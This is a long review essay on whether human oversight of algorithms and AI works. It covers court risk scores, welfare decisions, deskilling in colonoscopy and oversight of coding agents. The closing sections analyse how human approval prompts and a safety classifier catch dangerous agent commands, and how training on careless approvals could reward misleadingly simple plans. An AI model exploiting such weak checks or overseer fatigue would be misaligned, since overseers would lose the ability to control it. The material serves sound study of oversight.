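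### What the policies ask of people

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a person keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven require the person's input to be "meaningful".

Green thinks restrictions on solely automated decisions protect people least. In courts and child welfare agencies, a person normally makes the final decision, so the restrictions don't cover many of the most controversial algorithms. Other agencies can avoid the restrictions by having somebody sign off on the decisions.

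Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and Green cites evidence that they usually don't. London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake by overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

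A tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again leaves out things a judge must weigh, so a judge who departs from it is not always wrong. Judges' different treatment of Black and white defendants with the same score is harder to excuse. Green also mentions a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the tool's errors.

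Policies that require "meaningful" oversight usually call for an overseer who has the authority to override the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that most overseers in high-stakes settings already have this authority and tend to use it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check.

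An overseer who doesn't copy the score may still start to focus on what it measures. Judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score in experiments with simulated cases gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without realising that they had changed what they were deciding about.

Green attributes these failures partly to the irony Bainbridge described, that people must check a machine an organisation bought because it outperforms them. He considers checking a prediction harder than making one.

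### How a poor check protects the system

A policymaker who believes that somebody will catch a system's errors has less reason to ask whether it is good enough to use. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

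Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries remain. His dilemma is a little too simple, because a score could change the outcome in a few close cases without deciding the rest. But a judge would then have to know how much the score had influenced her, and people often don't notice such influence.

Relying on a human overseer also lets an organisation promote an algorithm, then play down its role when it is criticised. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. The service promoted it as objective and precise, but when critics objected, described it as only a second opinion that staff had to review.

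In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If detectives wrongly accept one false match in ten, out of 100 matches they will pursue about ten innocent people and at most four correctly matched people. The detectives may well have done poor work, but their superiors chose a system that depended almost entirely on them. Green thinks no amount of oversight could make this use acceptable and that governments should ban it.

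### Green's alternative

Green wants "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system and win public approval before using it. He does not want to remove the human or prohibit every algorithm.

The agency would first check whether the use is off limits, however accurate the algorithm is. It would then ask how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for the task, with stricter tests for higher stakes, and if outsiders can inspect how it works.

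| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In the hypothetical welfare office, adding up a year's earnings needs little discretion, so a well-tested system could do it. Deciding whether a family's circumstances amount to hardship needs much more. Green warns that too much human involvement in decisions that need little discretion could make the results worse.

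Testing an algorithm alone is not enough if a person will work with it. Green suggests that developers first study in a laboratory how laypeople use the algorithm, try to fix any problems, and then test the professionals who will oversee it. The agency adopting the algorithm would assume that the oversight doesn't work until evidence shows that it does. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the overseers, for instance by checking whether their overrides differ by the race of the people affected.

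The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would approve or reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on the technology they want, and the city council votes after a public discussion.

This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, which also knows most about it. But Green does not place the same burden on people who decide without an algorithm. If the welfare office's caseworkers are slow and inconsistent, they stay in charge under his default until somebody proves that a system would help. Green notes that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways without the algorithm. A council can also approve a report as carelessly as a caseworker approves a refusal, but voters at least know that the council is responsible.

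### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had limited control takes the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. Backup pipes did not help, because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and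 turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

The operators made the accident worse. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had given the operators misleading instruments. Headlines still blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

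Elish argues that safety certification can have the same effect. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. They raised the nose until the plane stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. At the most extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Nobody certifies how a pilot and an autopilot work together, so when their coordination fails, the pilot appears to be at fault.

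Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. By contrast, within about a day of the crash in Tempe, the police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault.

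Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators become crumple zones. Her idea also doesn't imply that every operator is innocent, since the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show.

### Who is negligent?

A court may also blame the overseer. In many countries, someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care can be liable for negligence. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary on the website of a Harvard law journal, examines this with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

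B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose skipping a second look at a brain scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $2 million. The expected loss is $200, so a radiologist should take the second look if it costs $50 of her time, but need not if it costs $500.

The formula assumes that the second look would work. Htin points out that a hospital may buy an AI tool because it detects patterns in the pixels that people cannot see. The radiologist could not verify that output, however long she spent. Her burden is effectively infinite, so she is not negligent under the formula. But a court may reason backwards from the injury and conclude that she must have been careless. Htin thinks this is especially likely with AI, because often nobody can reconstruct how the system went wrong.

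A human overseer can become what Htin and others call a "liability sponge". Social workers who use predictive scores, for example, can be accused of ignoring the data if they override a score and a child comes to harm, or of discrimination if they follow a score that is biased.

The employer will often bear the financial loss, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. But the overseer can still lose her job or licence. After the crash in Tempe, Uber settled with the victim's family, while the operator faced a criminal charge.

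Htin wants courts to look at the organisations instead. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities and training them for the system's failures. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed it had followed a recognised safety standard. Deployers and developers would both have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures. These rules are a proposal, although a Texas statute already protects developers who follow such standards.

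These duties would place more of the loss on those who can prevent it. However, Htin would also treat using an opaque system for important decisions as a breach unless the overseer has aids that show which data the system relied on. Green's evidence suggests that such aids may not help the overseer. And if a developer can escape liability by producing the right documents, the documents may become a cover, just as a signature can. Test results showing that overseers catch errors would be better evidence of reasonable care.

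### Humanwashing

An organisation can also advertise a human in the loop without disclosing how little that person may be able to do. *Humanwashing* names this practice after "greenwashing", which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

The phrase "in the loop" can provide cover because it has two meanings. If a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and nobody expects you to act. In engineering, a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A company can therefore use the phrase for an employee who only receives reports, and let customers imagine she is in control.

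*Humanwashing* suggests asking whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions and, if she takes part in decisions, what effect she has on them and whether anyone has evidence of it. If she has no evident effect, any claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. The law can encourage such claims. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that one did.

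DiNapoli (2026) writes in *The End of the Loop* that locating a human in or on the loop reassures people that somebody is accountable, but that military systems have become too complex for the idea to be useful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns organisations not to use a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

*Humanwashing* analyses language and does not investigate particular companies, so it cannot show how common the practice is. Some organisations that make these claims may believe them. That belief does not make their customers safer, but such organisations might be willing to test their overseers.

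### Does the presence of a human raise trust?

Humanwashing works only if people find the human reassuring. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux mentioned studies, without naming them, which suggest that people do. He added that trust predicts well whether people will use a system, so a business or government has a reason to mention the human whether or not she is effective.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* cites research by Sele and Chugunova (2024) suggesting that a human in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may make the decisions less accurate. Critics of oversight fear this combination. But willingness to use a system is not quite the same as public trust, because its users are often not the people it decides about.

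Green cites studies in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. These studies compare algorithms with people, so they don't show how much trust an overseer adds.

A better experiment would tell one group of welfare applicants that a system decides, a second that a caseworker reviews its decisions, and a third that the caseworker reviews them but catches only one error in five. If the second and third groups trusted the system equally, the caseworker's presence would be reassuring them however well she performed. If the third group trusted it less, publishing the share of errors that reviewers catch could stop organisations from gaining trust from a useless check.

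### The case for keeping a person

The critics have mostly described oversight that nobody designed properly. Sterz and colleagues list conditions that an organisation can try to meet, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which an organisation can measure. If a caseworker with eight minutes and no payslips misses errors, that is a reason to give her more time and better evidence. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, but calls its limit an open empirical question. He mentions cognitive forcing as one promising method.

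Bryson (2026) wrote *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* to persuade NATO members and their partners that people can keep control of AI, particularly in military settings. Bryson and Theodorou (2019) give the reasoning more clearly in an earlier chapter, *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that engineers and lawyers understand the problems of control fairly well and can solve them, but that the social and political will to hold people accountable for the AI they make and use is missing.

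Bryson and Green both want the organisations behind a system to answer for it. But Bryson's claim is about whether a society can control AI through engineering and law. It could be true even if most individual overseers fail, so it does not rebut Green's evidence about people who check single decisions.

Another argument for a human decision-maker doesn't rely on accuracy. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. Suppose two people with identical financial figures apply for help with rent, but one lost work because he was caring for his dying mother. A system that uses only the figures must treat them alike. A caseworker can listen to him and consider something that nobody thought to put on the form. He may be owed that hearing even if caseworkers make more mistakes than the system.

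Deciding how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for a hearing is a value judgement, and some of those mistakes would harm other applicants. Green also cites Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. An office could limit the extra mistakes by letting the system calculate income and leaving questions that call for judgement to the caseworker. The argument for a hearing supports human involvement only if the caseworker listens, because one who signs a refusal in two seconds gives the applicant neither a hearing nor a more accurate decision.

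### Does failure in one role count against the others?

Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. Most of his evidence therefore concerns people who work like cooperative team members, such as a judge using a risk score. Little of it applies to a supervisor who watches for a sudden rise in refusals, or an auditor who decides a sample of cases without seeing the scores, because they have different tasks and fail for different reasons. Davidovic makes the same point about policies on weapons.

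Some of the evidence does carry over. A reviewer who reads the score before she reconsiders a refusal is called a challenger, but like the judge, she has to assess a single output under the system's influence. Whether evidence about one overseer applies to another therefore depends on whether they do the same task, whatever their roles are called. Manheim and Homewood complain that writers on AI often confuse different kinds of supervision, which makes it harder to evaluate any of them.

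Green's worry about legitimacy applies to every role, because a city can defend a bad system by pointing to its auditor as easily as to its caseworkers. He adds that even perfect overseers could do harm if the system itself is unjust, for instance because it expands surveillance, since removing its errors would make it harder for critics to get it banned. This is a good reason to decide whether a use is acceptable before discussing who will oversee it. There is less reason to leave the errors in a system that nobody is likely to ban, because the people it misidentifies would suffer in the meantime.

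### When a weak check does harm

Whether a weak check does harm depends on what would have happened without it. In an invented example, the welfare office is considering a system that makes more errors than its caseworkers. The supplier promises that an overseer will catch 60% of the errors and never change a correct decision. She actually catches 20% of the errors and changes 1% of the correct decisions.

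| Arrangement | Errors in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the system | 600 |
| System alone | 1,000 |
| System with the promised overseer | 400 |
| System with the real overseer | 890 |

If the office would have bought the system anyway, the overseer prevents 110 errors. But if it bought the system only because of the promise, it now makes 290 more errors than before. Suppose that many offices face the same choice, and that the promise is decisive in a share q of those that buy. It does more harm than good on average if

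q × 290 > (1 − q) × 110

This is true when q is more than 27.5%. The threshold would be higher if the overseer were better, and there would be no harm if she brought the errors below 600. The threshold would also change if some errors were worse than others, or if the office spent the money it saved on something useful.

Green does not measure how often the promise of oversight determines whether a system is adopted. *Loomis* suggests that it can, because the court's approval depended on judges' discretion. But some agencies would probably buy a cheap system even without that promise, and removing the overseer there would only add errors.

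Green's requirement to test oversight before use would deal with both situations. The office in the example would learn to expect 890 errors, not 400, and could refuse to buy the system. An office that already had the system would learn that its overseer does some good but not nearly enough, and could improve her working conditions or go back to its caseworkers.

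## Can people keep the skill and attention that oversight needs?

An overseer who judges individual outputs has to know the work well enough to see when the system has done it badly. People gain that knowledge mostly by doing the work, and they get less practice once the system does it for them. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing her own. Eventually she may not notice that an important clause is missing. Better AI could therefore weaken oversight, which would be another of Bainbridge's ironies.

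The problem is more serious for some overseers than for others. The welfare supervisor who watches for a sudden rise in refusals uses a skill that the system has not taken over. The caseworker, who has to notice that the cleaner's busy month was an exception, is at greater risk of losing the skill needed to do so.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared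 these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

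Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

This fall does not prove that the doctors lost skill. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier and more tired doctors might find less. But the count includes only diagnostic examinations, which rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, leaving room for patients on the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may have grown much less. A stronger reason for doubt is that the patients from the waiting list may have differed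 from earlier patients in ways the researchers did not measure.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the tube, which can strongly affect how much they find. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

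Something seems to have lowered detection even when the AI tool was on. In a randomised trial, the same tool had increased detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of the examinations with AI, but they found them in only 25.3%. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have begun to look less carefully in every examination.

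### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

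| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial cannot rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall, to a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

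Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) suggests that using AI on some days does not always harm work on days without it. A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and over three years, adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI was installed continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

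In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs further testing. This seems right, because the fall may be real but not typical.

### Losing a skill, not using it and never learning it

When people do worse without AI, they may have lost a skill, or they may still have it but make less effort. Trainees may never have learned it. These problems need different remedies.

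*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of abilities people once had, caused by practising less on their own. Someone who has lost a skill does badly even when she tries hard, and needs practice to recover it. To demonstrate deskilling, researchers would therefore have to test people after long use of AI, under conditions that give them every reason to do their best.

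Someone who has stopped using a skill but not lost it should recover quickly once she knows she is on her own. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. In another, on mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Osmani doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The Hospitalist reports that Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves spoke of "a genuine change in behavior".

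Zhou cites similar evidence from outside medicine. In a study of essay writing, people who used ChatGPT showed the least brain engagement on an electroencephalogram. The researchers measured this during the writing, so it suggests less effort at the time rather than a lasting loss of ability.

A trainee who always works with AI may learn to check the spots it marks instead of learning to search. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but had no significant gain when they stopped using it, so it apparently didn't teach them to find more on their own. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial provides little evidence about trainees who use AI from their first day.

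An employer could easily overlook this problem. A hospital that compares each doctor's unaided work with her earlier results may notice a loss of skill, but a newcomer has no earlier results, so her supervisors would have to compare her with people who trained without AI.

### Oversight as a job

Even a skilled person may do the work poorly if the job is confusing or dull. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired.

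On reflection, the participants preferred to check the answers where a mistake was most likely or would matter most. They suggested looking at very high and very low marks, unusual answers and students the AI was about to fail. One participant who set out to protect students from failing through an AI error had a better experience than the others in the group. Participants also said they needed a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution and contact with other people.

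They then designed their own screens on paper. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because such buttons encourage people to grade every answer. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on what makes work satisfying to develop 12 points for designers to consider. They did not test whether the new designs would help people catch more errors. Some of the ideas could reduce the number caught. For example, giving the AI a friendly human face might make overseers less critical of it.

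A later study by some of the same researchers, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant in a real job, on a university statistics course. The assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and wrote comments on how it had behaved.

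The tutors found the work repetitive. They couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, and they missed the contact with students that they had in the rest of their job. The researchers made six changes in the ninth week.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tutors could filter conversations, for example by length | Seven of the eight valued the control, but the task still felt repetitive |
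| They could save a conversation for later | Some used this to discuss hard cases with colleagues |
| They received comments on their own reviews | One tutor valued these but wanted them sooner and more often |
| They could share conversations with other tutors | This created a sense of community, but most did not rate the work as more sociable |
| They could send messages to students | Some felt they could step in more directly, but one used the messages to criticise the AI |
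| The researchers adjusted the AI once, based on the tutors' comments | The purpose of the work became clearer, but tutors still doubted that their comments mattered |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported feeling more competent at the task. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for the lack of a link between what overseers do and how the system behaves. The tutors had also never agreed on what the AI should do. One realised that he had criticised something in one conversation that he wanted to see in another.

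The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, and it made six changes at once, so it cannot show what caused the improvement. It also measured how the tutors felt, not how many of the AI's mistakes they noticed, so they may have felt more competent without becoming better at overseeing the AI.

### What the remedies would cost

Regular work without AI is the most obvious way to keep a skill. *The oversight paradox* compares it to having pilots regularly fly without autopilot. But the Polish doctors already did 47% of their examinations without AI, and their detection in those examinations still fell. Practice may preserve a skill without ensuring that people make the effort to use it. The Japanese results are more encouraging, since half of the rooms there had no AI. An employer also needs some unaided work to tell whether people's performance is declining.

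The drawback of working without the AI depends on whether it can check the case afterwards. A radiologist can read a mammogram by herself and then look at the AI's marks, so the hospital loses only time. In a colonoscopy, the AI has to help while the camera is inside the patient. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 with AI than without it during the same months. If the difference was due to the AI, a centre that does 1,000 examinations and leaves the AI off in every tenth would miss adenomas in about three more patients than if it always used the AI.

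Rotation is another way to give people practice, because they spend part of the week doing the work and part overseeing the system. In the welfare office, a caseworker could decide applications without a score on some days and review the system's decisions on others. The tutors' experience offers some indirect support. Teaching gave them the contact with students that reviewing lacked, and one said reviewing the AI helped him think about how he taught. The office would have to train everyone for both jobs and would still need a way to hand over unfinished cases.

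A cap on caseload gives people more time and reduces fatigue, but it does not restore a lost skill, and it can be expensive. If the office gave its caseworker 20 minutes per file instead of eight, she would finish 24 files a day instead of 60, and the office would need two and a half times as many caseworkers to handle the same number of files. Participants in the grading workshops found a cheaper solution, which was to spend their time on fewer cases, but this works only if they choose those cases well.

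Feedback on past decisions has somewhat better support, because Berger and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when people learned the right answers. However, feedback only on overrides would be misleading, because it would never show the caseworker where she had wrongly left a decision alone. The office should also include a sample of cases in which she agreed with the system, and pay someone to establish the right answer for each. It could also tell her which of her corrections had led to a change in the system, something the tutors wanted to know about their own.

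Teaching people about AI is cheaper, but it may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained to understand AI still followed its wrong advice. The *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, goes further by covering how doctors acquire and maintain the competence to use AI tools. Experts agreed on it through a formal process.

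An employer can set aside a period for newcomers to train without AI. This is a difficult choice in medicine because inexperienced doctors may gain most from AI. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first, since it increased their detection and they showed no loss afterwards. In their trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100 when they worked without AI. At that rate, a trainee who did 300 examinations without AI would miss polyps in about 23 more patients than with it. A supervisor could prevent some of these misses by watching the AI's marks on a separate screen and speaking up before the examination ends. The trainee would still have to search for herself, but the hospital would have to pay for the supervisor's time.

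## Can one person oversee AI agents that act faster than people can read?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, taking actions as well as giving advice. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a fault in a website reads the code, changes several files, runs tests, and may delete data or send it to other computers. The person overseeing an agent has to judge many small actions that depend on one another, whereas a radiologist or caseworker usually judges one AI output at a time.

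Suppose the hypothetical welfare office asks an agent to clean up duplicate records. The agent lists applicants who share a name and date of birth, merges each pair of records, deletes the leftover ones and updates the payment list. Each step looks routine, but one pair of records belongs to two different people, and one of them stops receiving help with his rent. The supervisor who approved the deletion saw only a request to remove duplicates. To notice the mistake, she would have had to question a match the agent made several steps earlier.

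Small error rates also add up. If each of 40 steps has a 1% chance of a harmful mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 33% (1 − 0.99^40). If the agent takes those 40 steps in ten minutes, a person overseeing it has 15 seconds to check each step.

### Checking work that somebody else did

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that police forces cannot have both the time savings of general-purpose AI and a real human check on it. General-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, attempts almost any task a person can describe in words.

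A narrow tool might only score how closely two faces match. The officer who uses it doesn't repeat the calculation, but adds context that the tool lacks. When a general-purpose system summarises a case file, however, it does the analysis that she would otherwise have done. Unless she already knows what the file shows, she can only find an error by working it out herself, in which case the system has saved her no time.

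The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a file has 300 pages, and the summary contains 30 statements, each with a page reference. Reading the file at two minutes a page takes ten hours, while looking up 30 references takes perhaps half an hour. Checking the references would expose an invented or distorted statement, but it would not reveal that the summary leaves out a witness who saw someone else at the scene.

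Relins and Birks call the usual idea of a human in the loop "conceptually incoherent" for many such tasks. That goes too far, because half an hour of checking can catch some errors and still save most of the time the task would otherwise take. The police force must then decide whether catching some errors is enough. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed and reports no experiment of its own. It recommends using narrow tools wherever they are sufficient, and pausing operational police use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence of how it behaves in particular police tasks.

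### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities they need to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons for watching an agent while it works. Developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance, because the agent chooses its own steps. Checking only the final result may be too late, since the agent may already have deleted a file or exposed private data. But the user is usually the one who has to watch, and she has her own work to do. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and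 that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Over time, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, she also gets less practice at the task itself and becomes less able to recognise a bad action.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether people approve of what the systems do. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that look simpler than they are, even if no developer intends this. Such summaries and plans make careless approval even easier.

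These claims have uneven support. There is evidence that users prefer systems that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a potential risk without demonstrating it. The evidence on lost skills comes largely from other kinds of work, and the colonoscopy studies have mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues also blame oversight in their slogan for something that delegation causes. A programmer who lets an agent write all her code will lose practice whether or not she oversees it.

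Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Data on how people use coding agents offer a partial test of whether people can adapt.

### What people do with approval prompts

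Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For a long time, it asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

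A high approval rate does not prove this, because most of the requests may be harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

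Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been unusually hard for people too.

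The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also evaluating a product it wanted to promote. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so approval prompts would be a weak safeguard even if people caught several times as many at work.

People are less passive when an agent presents a whole plan. Users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have noticed a danger. But they can at least form an opinion about a plan.

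### From approving to watching

Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

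A favourable interpretation is that these users have moved from being in the loop to on the loop, which would be a sensible response to prompts that few people read.

The figures fit a less favourable interpretation equally well. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. Once she switches the approval requests off, she can stop it only by interrupting. Turns may also become longer. Suppose a turn contains ten actions for a new user and 40 for an experienced one. The new user then interrupts five times per 1,000 actions, and the experienced user only 2.25 times. To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group stops.

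*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reproduced, adds that part of the change may have nothing to do with oversight. The default setting required approval for each action, and users may have adjusted the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

Complex work seems to receive less human attention than simple work. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* puts the rate of human oversight at about 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, and 87% for simple ones. One would want the reverse if complex work is harder to check afterwards. Claude asks for clarification about twice as often on complex tasks, but it can do so only when it registers some uncertainty.

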